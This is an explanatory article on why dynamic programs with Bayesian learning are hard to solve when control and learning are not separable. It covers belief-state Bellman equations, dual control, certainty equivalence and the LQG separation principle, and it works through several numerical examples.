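# Why dynamic programs with Bayesian learning are usually intractable when control and learning cannot be separated

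## What is a dynamic program with learning?

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for choosing a sequence of actions when each action affects the situation the decision maker will face later. For example, a firm that invests this year will own the extra capital next year. In an ordinary dynamic program, the decision maker knows the rules of the system, including the probability of every random event. In a dynamic program with Bayesian learning, some feature of those rules is unknown. The decision maker starts with a probability distribution over what that feature might be, updates it as observations come in, and chooses each action knowing that later choices will be based on more information. These problems arise in control engineering, economics, statistics and computer science. They are usually very hard to solve unless the decision maker can estimate the unknown feature first and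 optimise afterwards with no loss.

The formulation dates from around 1960. Bellman and Kalaba presented a general theory of adaptive processes in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), and Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). A dual controller mixes trial actions, which help it learn about the system it controls, with directive actions, which bring that system to the required state.

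### Planning when the rules are known

In any dynamic program, a decision maker observes a state s, chooses an action a and collects a payoff π that may depend on the next state. The state contains whatever matters for the current choice, such as capital, position or a wage offer. The next state s′ is drawn from a probability distribution Q(s′ | s, a). The aim is to maximize the expected sum of payoffs, usually with later payoffs discounted by a factor δ per period.

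The value function V(s) is the best expected total payoff obtainable from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of E[ π(s, a, s′) + δV(s′) ]

In words, the value of being in s is the payoff of the best action now plus the average discounted value of the next state. The equation rests on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it produced. In a problem about costs, the maximum becomes a minimum, and engineers call V the cost-to-go. If the number of periods is fixed, the decision maker solves the last period first, because there is no future to consider, and then works backwards.

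Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, illustrate the procedure with an unemployed worker who lives for two periods. The worker receives a wage offer and can either accept it for both periods or live on unemployment compensation and draw a new offer in the second. For example, suppose offers are 10 or 20 with equal probability, compensation is 8 and the discount factor is 0.9. A worker still unemployed in the second period accepts either offer, since both exceed 8, so the expected wage is 15. Refusing the first offer is therefore worth 8 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5. Accepting 10 is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 and accepting 20 is worth 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38, so the worker should refuse 10 and accept 20.

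Sargent and Stachurski point out that this calculation assumes the worker knows how to compute the expected values, which here requires knowing the odds of a good offer. If the chance of a 20 were below two in nine, refusing would be worth less than 19 and the worker should take the 10.

### Adding an unknown parameter

Suppose now that the law of motion, Q_θ(s′ | s, a), depends on a parameter θ that the decision maker does not know, such as the chance of a good wage offer. The best plan for one θ is generally a poor plan for another. van Hee (1978), a monograph on controlling systems whose laws are partly unknown, notes that one strategy is best for every value of the parameter only in trivial cases. The decision maker therefore needs a way to trade off performance across the possible values. One could guard against the worst θ. The Bayesian approach instead weights the possible values by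 a prior distribution b(θ) and maximises the average payoff under those weights.

After taking action a in state s and seeing the system move to s′, the decision maker revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) Q_θ(s′ | s, a) / Σ b(θ̃) Q_θ̃(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all the candidate values θ̃. Each value of θ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what happened. The denominator is the overall probability that the decision maker attached to the observation beforehand, and dividing by it makes the new weights add up to one.

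The old state is no longer enough to choose by. Imagine two workers who both hold an offer of 10. One has seen offers of 20 in nearly every earlier period, the other has seen nothing but 10s. The first has good reason to hold out and the second does not, though the offer on the table is the same. The state has to include whatever separates them. The full history would do, but it grows longer every period. The current belief b does the same job, because every forecast about the future depends on the past only through b. So the decision maker carries a pair (s, b), the physical state and the belief state, and the Bellman equation becomes:

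V(s, b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) Σ Q_θ(s′ | s, a) [ π(s, a, s′) + δV(s′, b′) ]

with the sums over θ and s′, and with b′ from Bayes' rule. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, write down an equation of this form for a saver who does not know the distribution of returns: s is income, the action is how much of it to save, and next year's income both pays for consumption and carries news about the returns.

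The equation uses the belief b to weight the possible outcomes in today's forecast, and the revised belief b′ to calculate tomorrow's value. An adaptive planner replaces b′ with b on the right-hand side. This planner still forecasts sensibly today and revises beliefs every period, but always plans as if there were nothing more to learn.

The decision maker does not know the law of motion of s, but does know the law of motion of the pair (s, b), because the belief gives the probability of each observation and Bayes' rule gives the next belief. This turns a problem with an unknown law into one with a known law on a larger state space. Van Hee credits Bellman with noticing this. Karl Hinderer gave the first systematic proof in 1970, for countable sets of states and actions, and Ulrich Rieder soon extended it to much more general spaces. In principle, the theory of ordinary dynamic programming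 therefore carries over. The difficulty is the size of the new state, since b is a whole probability distribution.

Actions may or may not influence what the decision maker learns. *Investment in a Monopoly with Bayesian Learning* (Koulovatianos, Mirman and Santugini, 2011) describes a monopolist who sets quantities and observes prices. If the firm knows its demand curve and the only unknown is the average size of random demand shocks, learning is passive, because the firm can calculate each shock from the price and quantity and so gets the same information whatever quantity it chooses. If the demand curve contains the unknown parameter, some quantities make the resulting price more informative than others, and the firm can choose a quantity partly for that reason. Economists call this active learning, or experimentation; control theorists speak of a dual effect.

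### Squeezing a belief into a few numbers

A value function whose argument is itself a function is awkward to analyse and impossible to tabulate. Bellman and Kalaba recognised this problem and regarded their way around it as the decisive step. In their example, a system's position receives a random kick each period, of size 1 with unknown probability p and size 0 otherwise. If the controller has seen j ones and k zeros, the posterior density of p is proportional to pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ times the prior density. For a fixed prior, the two counts therefore determine the belief, regardless of the order of the kicks. The state can then be described by a position and two whole numbers instead of a position and a function.

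Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, meaning a function of the data that leads to the same posterior as the data themselves, whatever the prior. Updating is simpler still when the prior belongs to a conjugate family, because the posterior then belongs to the same family. The beta distributions are a conjugate family for success-or-failure data. Their densities are proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where p is the probability of success. A beta(α, β) prior followed by j successes and k failures gives a beta(α + j, β + k) posterior, with mean (α + j)/(α + β + j + k), so updating the belief only requires adding to two counts.

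The normal distribution works the same way. Suppose observations are normal with an unknown mean and a known precision h (one over the variance), and the prior on the mean is normal with mean m and precision τ. After J observations with average x̄, the posterior is normal with precision τ + Jh and mean (τm + Jhx̄)/(τ + Jh), a weighted average of the prior mean and the data. Koulovatianos and colleagues use this case for their monopolist, with the logarithm of the demand shock normally distributed. Because learning is passive, the firm's precision rises by the same Jh each period no matter what the firm does.

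Koulovatianos and colleagues go further and argue that a dynamic program with learning cannot be solved, by formula or by computer, without sufficient statistics and conjugate families. Otherwise, they point out, the state may be infinite-dimensional, and the posterior may belong to a different family from the prior, so that no fixed list of numbers describes the belief from one period to the next. Their claim is close to right for exact solutions with continuous parameters, but too strong as a general rule. Koulovatianos and colleagues acknowledge that when θ can take only finitely many values, the belief is a finite list of probabilities whatever the distribution of the data. Bellman and Kalaba's counts also work with any prior on p, though a beta prior makes the integrals easy.

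### Why beliefs have no predictable drift

Bayesian beliefs have a property that later arguments about experimentation depend on. Before seeing an observation, the decision maker's expected posterior equals the prior. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give the short proof. Weight each possible posterior by the probability of the observation y that would produce it:

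Σ p(θ | y) p(y) = Σ p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(θ) Σ p(y | θ) = p(θ)

The sums are over y. The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the last holds because the probabilities of all possible observations add up to one. Probabilists call a process with this property a martingale. A player's fortune in a fair game is another example, because its expected value after the next round equals its value now.

A Bayesian belief has an expected change of zero, but its possible changes can be very unequal in size. In an example from Metodiev and colleagues, an analyst gives equal prior weight to the hypotheses that a coin is fair and that its bias could be anything. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 16/19, about 0.84. The analyst then expects another head with probability 0.80. A head would raise the probability of the second hypothesis to about 0.90, and a tail would lower it to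 0.60. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall balance exactly, so the expected value is still 16/19. If the analyst could foresee a rise on average, the probability should already be higher.

Because beliefs follow a martingale, no action can raise or lower the expected next belief. An action can only change how widely the next belief is likely to vary around the current one. An uninformative action leaves the belief unchanged, and an informative one spreads out the possible next beliefs.

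### A two-period example

A small example shows why the spread matters. A decision maker chooses between two options in each of two periods, with no discounting. The safe option always pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 or nothing, and its probability of paying 1 is either 0.8 or 0.3. The decision maker's prior puts probability 0.35 on the 0.8 case. There is no physical state, so only the belief links the periods.

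The risky option's expected payoff in a single period is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.475, which is less than the alternative's 0.5. But trying it also produces information, and Bayes' rule gives the updated belief after each result.

| Result of trying the risky option | Probability | Belief that its success rate is 0.8 | Expected payoff if tried again | Best second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
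| Success | 0.475 | 0.589 | 0.595 | Risky |
| Failure | 0.525 | 0.133 | 0.367 | Safe |

After a success the decision maker stays with the risky option and expects 0.595. After a failure the safe option and its 0.5 are better. The plan that opens with the risky option is therefore worth

0.475 + 0.475 × 0.595 + 0.525 × 0.5 = 1.02

Choosing the safe option first reveals nothing, so the belief stays at 0.35 and the plan chooses the safe option again, for a total of 1.00. The optimal first choice is therefore the option with the lower expected payoff today.

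The whole advantage comes from being able to react. A decision maker who had to fix both choices in advance would expect 0.975 from risky-then-safe, 0.95 from risky-then-risky and 1.00 from playing safe twice, so they would play safe twice. Bellman and Kalaba stressed that choosing stage by stage and choosing everything at the start are equivalent in deterministic systems, but only in special situations in stochastic ones. The adaptive planner compares 0.475 with 0.5, expects its beliefs not to change, and also plays safe in both periods, so it learns nothing.

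Trying the risky option lowers today's expected payoff by 0.025, from 0.5 to 0.475, but raises the second period's by 0.045, from 0.5 to 0.545. The plan that starts with the risky option is therefore better by 0.02. In the last period, a decision maker with belief b in the good case gets the larger of 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.5b. This payoff is flat up to b = 0.4 and rises from there, so it is convex, and spreading out the belief around a fixed average can raise the expected payoff but never lower it. A trial moves b from 0.35 to either 0.589, where the last-period payoff is above 0.5, or 0.133, where it is still 0.5. The prospect of a second period also lowers the belief at which the risky option becomes worth trying, from 0.4 to 0.325.

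Esponda and Pouzo note that this reasoning is general when beliefs are the only link between periods. In that case, convexity and the martingale property together ensure that experimentation never has negative value. This value is that of the information alone, before subtracting any current payoff given up to obtain it. They show that the value of experimentation can be negative when the problem also includes a physical state.

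### The unknown-gain problem

The two-option example is small enough to solve by hand. A problem that is barely more complicated, and that keeps the same tension in continuous form, has served control theorists and economists as a test case for decades. In each period the decision maker chooses a number u and then observes

y = θu + e

where e is random noise, normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and drawn afresh each time. The constant θ is the gain, the strength with which the action moves the output, and the decision maker does not know it. The aim is to keep y close to a target r. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, analysed a problem of this type in economics, as a regression with an unknown slope, and found a trade-off between stabilising the output and experimenting to learn the slope. Experimentation becomes an important consideration, Prescott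 concluded, when uncertainty about the slope is large.

Let the belief about θ be normal with mean m and variance P, written N(m, P). Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the likelihood of the observed y. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the product is

−(θ − m)²/(2P) − (y − θu)²/2

This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is again normal and two numbers continue to describe the belief. Collecting the terms in θ² gives the new precision, 1/P′ = 1/P + u², or

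P′ = P/(1 + Pu²)

Collecting the terms in θ gives m′/P′ = m/P + uy, which rearranges to

m′ = m + [Pu/(1 + Pu²)](y − um)

The last factor, y − um, is the forecast error, the gap between the output and what the decision maker expected. It equals u(θ − m) + e, so before the observation it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + Pu². Multiplying that variance by the square of the coefficient in front gives P²u²/(1 + Pu²), and this is exactly P − P′. The update of the mean therefore has a compact form:

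m′ = m + √(P − P′)·w

where w is a standard normal variable. The martingale property is visible at a glance, since w has mean zero. The formula also ties the two halves of the belief together, because the variance that the decision maker removes from the belief about θ reappears as variance in where the new estimate will land. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use a consequence of this: m² + P, the expected square of θ, stays the same on average whatever u is.

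The action u controls how fast P falls. Starting from P = 1, u = 1 cuts the variance to 0.5 and u = 2 cuts it to 0.2, while u = 0 leaves it at 1 because the output is then pure noise. Each period adds u² to the precision, whereas the monopolist's passive learning added a constant. The decision maker knows P′ as soon as they choose u, before seeing y. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, observe that, given the random draw w, u affects the next belief only through the size of the variance reduction, and that any reduction smaller than P can be achieved with a finite u.

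What remains is the cost. With squared deviations from the target, the expected cost of one period is E(y − r)² = (mu − r)² + Pu² + 1. Let V_n(m, P) be the lowest expected total cost with n periods left and no discounting, and set V_0 = 0. The Bellman equation is

V_n(m, P) = min over u of { (mu − r)² + Pu² + 1 + E V_(n−1)(m + √(P − P′)·w, P′) }

The first term falls as the expected output mu nears the target. The second penalises large actions in proportion to the uncertainty about their effect. The action u also affects the expected future cost through P′, because a larger action brings more information. When m = 0, the decision maker has no idea even of the sign of the gain, and the one-period cost is r² + Pu² + 1. This cost is lowest at u = 0, which reveals nothing about the gain. An adaptive planner who starts with m = 0 therefore chooses zero in every period and keeps the same belief.

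## What does it mean for control and learning to be separable?

In the unknown-gain problem, the adaptive planner can stay at zero forever, whereas a planner who allows for later learning may do better by trying another action. In other problems, the two planners choose the same actions, so the decision maker loses nothing by ignoring future changes in beliefs. Some economists then call control and learning separable. Control theorists use the word for several related properties, not all of which match the economists' meaning.

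### Three planners

The economists' definition comes from a model of economic growth in *Optimal Growth and Uncertainty* (Koulovatianos, Mirman and Santugini, 2008). Each period a planner divides output y between consumption c and capital y − c. Next period's output is f(y − c, η), where η is a random production shock whose distribution depends on a parameter θ. The planner observes each shock directly, so learning is passive. The three planners solve different equations, in which U(c) is the utility of consumption.

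Informed: V(y) = max over c of { U(c) + δE_θ V(f(y − c, η)) }

Adaptive: V(y; b) = max over c of { U(c) + δE_b V(f(y − c, η); b) }

Learning: V(y, b) = max over c of { U(c) + δE_b V(f(y − c, η), b′) }

The informed planner knows θ and so uses the true distribution of the shock. The other two planners average over the possible distributions using the belief b, but only the learning planner accounts for the revision of that belief to b′.

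Comparing the informed and adaptive planners isolates the effect of not knowing θ, while comparing the adaptive and learning planners isolates the effect of anticipating what the planner will learn from the data. Koulovatianos and colleagues treat control and learning as separable when the adaptive and learning planners behave identically.

### Two ways for separation to fail

Separation always holds when learning is passive and beliefs are the only link between periods. Without a physical state, the Bellman equation becomes

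V(b) = max over a of { E_b π(a) + δE_b V(b′) }

If the action doesn't affect b′, the second term is the same for every a. The best action is therefore the one with the highest expected payoff today, which the adaptive planner also chooses. The learning planner may expect a higher total because better information will help later, but today's action can't improve that information.

This argument fails when there is a dual effect, because the second term then depends on the action, as it did in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky option.

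Separation can also fail when no action affects the information. In the growth model, the production shock determines both next period's output and next period's belief. To see why this matters in a simpler case, suppose a farmer has one sack of grain and wants as much grain as possible after two seasons. A merchant offers to take the sack today and deliver 1.6 sacks at the end. Otherwise the farmer can plant the sack and replant the harvest. A wet season doubles the grain and a dry season halves it. The chance of a wet season is either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal prior probability. The farmer sees the weather whether or not they plant.

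An adaptive farmer expects each season to multiply the grain by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Two seasons would then give 1.56 sacks, so this farmer accepts the merchant's offer. A learning farmer notices that a wet first season would raise the expected second multiplier to 1.44, while a dry one would lower it to 1.06. Planting is therefore worth

0.5 × 2 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.06 = 1.70

and the learning farmer refuses. Both multipliers exceed 1, so the farmer replants whatever the weather, and the news never changes a later action. It matters to the first decision because a wet season brings more grain and better prospects together.

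A shared shock is not essential either. Suppose a firm can build a factory for 4 this year or next year. The factory will be worth 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and news next year will reveal which. Building now yields an average profit of 1. Waiting and building only after good news yields an average of 3 next year, which is worth 2.7 today at a discount factor of 0.9. The adaptive firm does not expect the news to change its mind, so it values waiting at 0.9 and builds at once. The physical link matters here because the firm cannot undo an early decision to build.

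Some problems with passive learning and a physical link are still separable. In the monopoly model, the demand shock multiplies revenue, and capital evolves without randomness. Koulovatianos and colleagues find that learning does not affect the firm's behaviour if the firm has no costs. The expected shock then scales the value of every production plan by the same factor, both today and at any later date, so it cannot change which plan is best. Costs do not scale with the shock, so if the firm has costs, its beliefs can affect which plan is best.

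In many engineering problems, the control moves the physical state and also has a dual effect, meaning that it influences how much can be learned from later measurements. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, simulated such a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters.

| | Actions do not affect information | Actions affect information |
|---|---|---|
| **No physical link** | A monopolist without capital learns the average demand shock. Always separable. | A controller learns an unknown gain. Generally not separable. |
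| **Physical link** | A growth planner observes production shocks. Sometimes separable, though not in this example. | A controller steers a moving system with unknown parameters. Generally not separable. |

Economists first studied experimentation without a physical link, in papers such as Prescott's. Models that combined experimentation with capital accumulation began with Freixas in 1981.

### Separation in control theory

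Control theorists usually treat the state itself as uncertain. The controller has to estimate a changing state x from noisy measurements. An unknown parameter can be included as an extra, constant component of the state.

In its weakest sense, separation means that the controller can first compute the probability distribution of the state and then choose an action as a function of that distribution. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, divides controllers into an estimation strategy and an actuation strategy in this sense, even for a machine-repair problem in which the operator can order a diagnosis. This separation is the belief-state reformulation, which is available whenever the controller remembers all past actions and observations, so it is not evidence that the adaptive planner's policy is optimal.

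A stronger version allows the controller to keep only the best estimate, x̂, the expected value of the state given the data. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, define separation as the existence of an optimal policy that uses the data only through x̂. Certainty equivalence is stronger again. Let φ(x) be the best action when the controller observes x exactly and there is no noise. Then

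separation: u = ψ(x̂), for some function ψ

certainty equivalence: u = φ(x̂)

Certainty equivalence therefore implies separation in this sense, but the reverse is false, because ψ may differ from φ.

The unknown-gain problem is separable only in the weakest sense. With one period left, the action that minimises (mu − r)² + Pu² + 1 is u = rm/(m² + P), which depends on the variance P as well as the estimate m. If r = 6, m = 2 and P = 1, the best action is 2.4, while treating the estimate m as the true θ gives r/m = 3.

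The phrase "put the estimate in place of the unknown" can be ambiguous. Many textbook definitions replace every random quantity by its mean, but van de Water and Willems (1981) showed in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* that the result depends on how one writes the problem. Suppose a quantity a is equally likely to be 1 or 9, so its mean is 5. Its square root b is then equally likely to be 1 or 3, so its mean is 2. Replacing a by its mean gives 5, but writing a as b² and replacing b by its mean gives 4, so the same system leads to two different "equivalent" problems.

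Their remedy is to find the best action for each possible value of everything uncertain, and then average those actions given the data. This average does not depend on the notation, but it can differ from the action based on the average parameter. If r = 6 and θ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the ideal actions are 6 and 2, which average to 4, whereas the average parameter of 2 gives an action of 3. The action that minimises the expected cost in one period is 2.4.

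Economists and control theorists also seem to contradict each other. Koulovatianos and colleagues write that certainty equivalence does not imply the separation of control and learning, but they mean certainty equivalence with respect to the production shock. In the special case they solve, only the mean of the shock matters when θ is known. Their planner still has to account for uncertainty about θ and for how that uncertainty will change.

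In networked control, an encoder turns measurements into messages for the controller, and separation instead means that engineers can design the two devices separately. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) notes that certainty-equivalent control laws can be optimal even when separated designs may not be.

### Neutrality and certainty equivalence

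Feldbaum called a control problem neutral when it has no dual effect. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) defines this as the case where moments measuring the controller's remaining uncertainty, such as the variance, are the same as they would have been with every action set to zero. The unknown-gain problem is not neutral, because the posterior variance P/(1 + Pu²) depends on u.

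Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, instead requires that the distribution of the state, given the past measurements and actions, not depend on the rules that produced those actions. Read literally, this condition would classify the unknown-gain problem as neutral, because m and P can be calculated from the past values of u and y without knowing why the controller chose u. Yet Başar counts problems with persistent unknown parameters as non-neutral. The definition in terms of actions avoids this conflict.

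Patchell and Jacobs distinguished separability, neutrality and certainty equivalence in the early 1970s. In a companion paper, *Caution and probing in stochastic control* (Jacobs and Patchell, 1972), they examined two solved problems and concluded that controllers may need to add caution and probing outside the standard setting of linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Neutrality does not guarantee separation in the economists' sense. The growth planner cannot affect the information, but still gains from anticipating it. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) showed in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* that neutrality does imply certainty equivalence in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They also claimed the converse, that a problem in this class can be certainty equivalent for all cost weights only if it is neutral. Derpich and Yüksel found an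 error in the proof of the converse and constructed a counterexample.

In the counterexample, the state starts at a normally distributed value with mean zero, and the controller observes nothing in the first period. In the second period it learns only whether the state is positive or negative. Since the first estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent first action is also zero. A non-zero action would shift the state and change how informative its sign is, so the problem has a dual effect. But the sign is most informative when the state's distribution is centred on zero. Observing it then removes 64% of the variance on average, compared with 44% if the mean is one standard deviation away. The zero action is therefore best for both control and learning, so certainty equivalence still holds.

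In other problems, the certainty-equivalent action is the worst one for learning. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyses linear systems in which the control changes how the sensor responds to the state. If the initial estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent controller again does nothing, but here that can leave the most uncertainty about the state. The controller may then be at a local maximum of the total cost.

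A dual effect can also be harmless if the information gained does not change expected future costs. Wang and colleagues study the unknown-gain model with current costs that the certainty-equivalent action minimises. If the future cost were m² + P, whose expected value does not depend on u, that action would also minimise the total cost. Their result covers only a single step of the Bellman equation with a given future cost, and does not show that solving the whole problem would produce such a cost.

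### Feedback and closed-loop policies

Control theorists call the adaptive planner's policy a feedback policy and the learning planner's a closed-loop policy. Engineers often use the two terms interchangeably, but Tse distinguishes them by what the controller knows when it chooses an action. A feedback policy uses past measurements and their statistical properties. A closed-loop policy also uses the fact that more measurements will arrive, and the probabilities of their possible values.

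A closed-loop controller cannot know future measurements, but it can calculate how it would respond to each possible result and weight those responses by their probabilities. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this preposterior analysis in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976). The two-option example used this kind of calculation.

The adaptive planner follows a feedback policy, and so does a controller who uses what engineers call open-loop feedback control. Each period, this controller plans a whole sequence of actions as if no more observations will come, carries out the first, and plans again after the next observation. Both controllers revise their beliefs, but any learning is what Tse calls accidental, because neither chooses an action for the information it will bring.

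Every feedback policy is also a closed-loop policy, since a controller can ignore what it knows about future measurements. The optimal closed-loop policy therefore does at least as well as any feedback policy. In the standard problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, the optimal closed-loop policy is itself a feedback policy. Separability in the economists' sense also means that a feedback policy is optimal, specifically the adaptive planner's.

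Bar-Shalom and Tse emphasise that only a closed-loop policy can learn actively. The farmer example shows that anticipating information can be valuable even when active learning is impossible.

### What "intractable" means here

Koulovatianos and colleagues write that, without separability, dynamic programs with learning are in general "intractable, i.e., they are not solvable either analytically or numerically". They give the two reasons discussed earlier, the size of the belief state and the lack of a fixed family for the posteriors. They add that, with an infinite horizon, the value function has to account for beliefs that the planner will update infinitely many times.

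Their concern is whether anyone can describe the optimal policy and study its properties, not whether one exists. The qualifier "in general" also matters, because the same paper goes on to solve a non-separable growth model exactly. The engineers Bar-Shalom and Tse similarly wrote that the optimum was known for only a few stochastic control problems, and that the problems had too many dimensions to solve numerically.

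The claim about numerical solutions does not hold for every non-separable problem. Bar-Shalom and Tse themselves estimated the optimal first action in several two-period problems with an unknown gain by simulating each candidate action 10,000 times and looking for the lowest average cost.

Separability helps because the planner can treat the belief as fixed. The growth planner could then solve an ordinary dynamic program in output alone, and solve it again with new probabilities after the next shock. Without separability, the value of today's choice depends on the values at all the beliefs the planner might hold later.

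## Under what conditions does separation hold?

Separation always holds when learning is passive and beliefs are the only link between periods. Most control problems also have a physical state, and separation then requires special assumptions. The best-known set of assumptions is linear dynamics, quadratic costs and additive noise.

### Linear dynamics, quadratic costs and additive noise

Derpich and Yüksel trace the term "certainty equivalence" to the economics literature, citing early works including Herbert Simon's *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function* (1956) and Henri Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). Simon studied a planner with quadratic costs who does not know the future values of an outside variable, such as sales. To find the best first action, the planner can replace each unknown future value with its expected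 value and solve the problem as if there were no uncertainty. Theil extended the result to more general planning problems.

For example, suppose a firm has x units in stock, produces u more and then faces demand d, with mean d̄ and variance σ². It pays u² for production and the square of whatever stock or backlog remains. The expected cost is

u² + E(x + u − d)² = u² + (x + u − d̄)² + σ²

The variance raises the expected cost but does not interact with u, so it cannot affect the decision. The firm should produce (d̄ − x)/2. With 2 units in stock and a mean demand of 10, it produces 4, whether demand is certain to be 10 or equally likely to be 5 or 15. In the uncertain case, the expected cost is higher by 25 regardless of how much the firm produces.

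This depends on the assumptions. If a backlog cost more than a surplus of the same size, the firm would usually produce more when demand was more variable. If the machines had an unknown yield θ and production added θu to the stock, the expected cost would include the variance of θ multiplied by u², so a large production run would carry more risk than a small one.

The result also covers some kinds of learning. Suppose the firm does not know its mean demand and revises its forecast as orders arrive. High demand then lowers the stock and raises the forecast. The farmer in the earlier example made the wrong choice by ignoring a similar link between the harvest and future prospects, but the firm can safely ignore this one. Its expected future cost includes the covariance between next period's stock and forecast, but production does not change that covariance because it only shifts the stock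 by a known amount. An adaptive firm therefore produces the same amount as a firm that anticipates learning.

### Controlling a hidden state

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, or LQG, adds noisy measurements. In its simplest form there is one state variable x, which the controller never sees directly:

x′ = fx + gu + v

y = x + w

The coefficients f and g are known. The noises v and w are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ² and τ². The cost is qx² + cu² in each period and qx² for the final state. Let x̂ and Σ be the mean and variance of x given the data so far.

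To solve the problem backwards, suppose that next period's cost-to-go has the form A′E(x′²) + B′, where A′ is a known number and today's action does not affect B′. This is true at the end, where A′ = q and B′ = 0. Apart from B′ and the cost of the current state, the controller has to minimise

cu² + A′E(fx + gu + v)² = cu² + A′(fx̂ + gu)² + A′f²Σ + A′σ²

The last two terms do not contain u. Minimising the others gives

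u = −[fgA′/(c + g²A′)] x̂

A controller who could see x would multiply it by the same number, known as the feedback gain. This is certainty equivalence. Putting the best action back into the cost gives a cost-to-go of the same form, AE(x²) + B, with

A = q + f²A′ − (fgA′)²/(c + g²A′)

B = A′σ² + [(fgA′)²/(c + g²A′)]Σ + E(B′)

The equation for A, a Riccati equation, involves no measurements, so the controller can calculate every feedback gain before the process starts. The bracketed term in the equation for B is the amount that each unit of uncertainty about the state adds to the expected loss.

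If f, g, q and c all equal 1, for instance, the last action is −0.5x̂ and the one before it is −0.6x̂. If the estimate x̂ is 10 at the last decision, the action is −5 whether the variance around that estimate is 1 or 100. Each unit of variance still adds to the expected cost, by 0.5 at the last decision and 0.9 at the one before.

One step is still missing. B′ contains future values of Σ, so the argument only works if today's action cannot affect them. Before the next measurement, the variance of the state is f²Σ + σ². The measurement then reduces it to

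Σ′ = (f²Σ + σ²)τ² / (f²Σ + σ² + τ²)

and u does not appear. The reason is that the controller knows g and u, and can subtract gu from the next state's forecast and measurement. What is left is the measurement it would have had from a system that nobody was controlling.

This subtraction does not require normal noise, although normal noise makes the estimate x̂ easy to compute. With other distributions, Σ may depend on which measurements arrive, but not on the actions. Derpich and Yüksel note that separation still holds in that case, but x̂ is no longer a linear function of the data.

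In continuous time, it is harder to prove that the error covariance does not depend on the control. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, describe how the early literature often made the mistake of assuming this without proof. In discrete time, each action depends only on earlier measurements, so one can subtract the effect of past actions from the measurements period by period. In continuous time, measurements and actions affect each other without delay. A nonlinear control law also makes the measurements non-normal, and proving that such a law extracts no extra information takes some work. Even a short delay in processing the data would remove the difficulty.

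W. M. Wonham published an influential proof of separation in 1968. It covers control laws that depend on the state estimate and do not change too abruptly with it, and it allows more general costs than quadratic ones. But it requires restrictive technical assumptions, including that there are as many measurements as state variables. Georgiou and Lindquist instead require the feedback loop to have exactly one solution for every possible path of the noise. Their proof allows both the control law and the noise to jump, though they admit that the requirement can be hard to check.

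### What breaks when a coefficient is unknown

Now suppose that the controller can see x exactly, but does not know one of the coefficients in

x′ = fx + gu + d + v

where d is a constant. Each observed change in the state carries some information about the unknown coefficient. With a normal prior, the precision of the belief rises every period by an amount that depends on which coefficient it is.

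| Unknown coefficient | Gain in precision per period | Effect of the action on this gain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant d | 1/σ² | None |
| Input coefficient g | u²/σ² | Immediate |
| State coefficient f | x²/σ² | Delayed, because u changes later values of x |

An unknown d is like the firm's unknown mean demand, and the problem remains certainty equivalent. The other two cases have a dual effect.

Take the case of an unknown g, with mean m and variance P. In the last decision the controller minimises

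cu² + q[(fx + mu)² + Pu² + σ²]

The term Pu² makes it optimal to act less strongly than under certainty equivalence, but it would not make the problem hard by itself. If g took a new random value every period, with a known mean and variance, there would be nothing to learn and P would never change. The cost-to-go would stay quadratic in x, and the controller could still calculate all the feedback gains in advance, using a formula that includes P.

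The LQG argument fails when g is constant, the controller can learn it, and more than one decision is left. The action u then affects next period's variance through 1/P′ = 1/P + u²/σ². The coefficient A′ was a known number in the LQG problem, but it now depends on the next belief, which depends on u and on what the controller observes. The controller also cannot subtract gu, because it does not know g.

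### Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem

The LQG argument used the form of the sensor only at the end, to show that the action does not affect Σ. Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1974 theorem builds on this by allowing any kind of measurement, including a sensor that reports only whether the state is positive, in systems with known linear dynamics, additive noise and quadratic costs. They claimed that certainty equivalence is optimal in such a system for every choice of cost weights if and only if past actions do not affect the covariance of the estimation error.

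The "if" part follows from the derivation above. If no action can change the future values of Σ, no action can change B′, and the certainty-equivalent action minimises everything else.

For the "only if" part, Bar-Shalom and Tse supposed that certainty equivalence is optimal but that the action affects the expected value of B′. The certainty-equivalent action must then minimise E(B′) as well as the other terms. But that action changes with c, the cost of acting today, while B′ does not depend on c, so the minimum of E(B′) stays where it was. They concluded that the certainty-equivalent action could not minimise E(B′) for every c.

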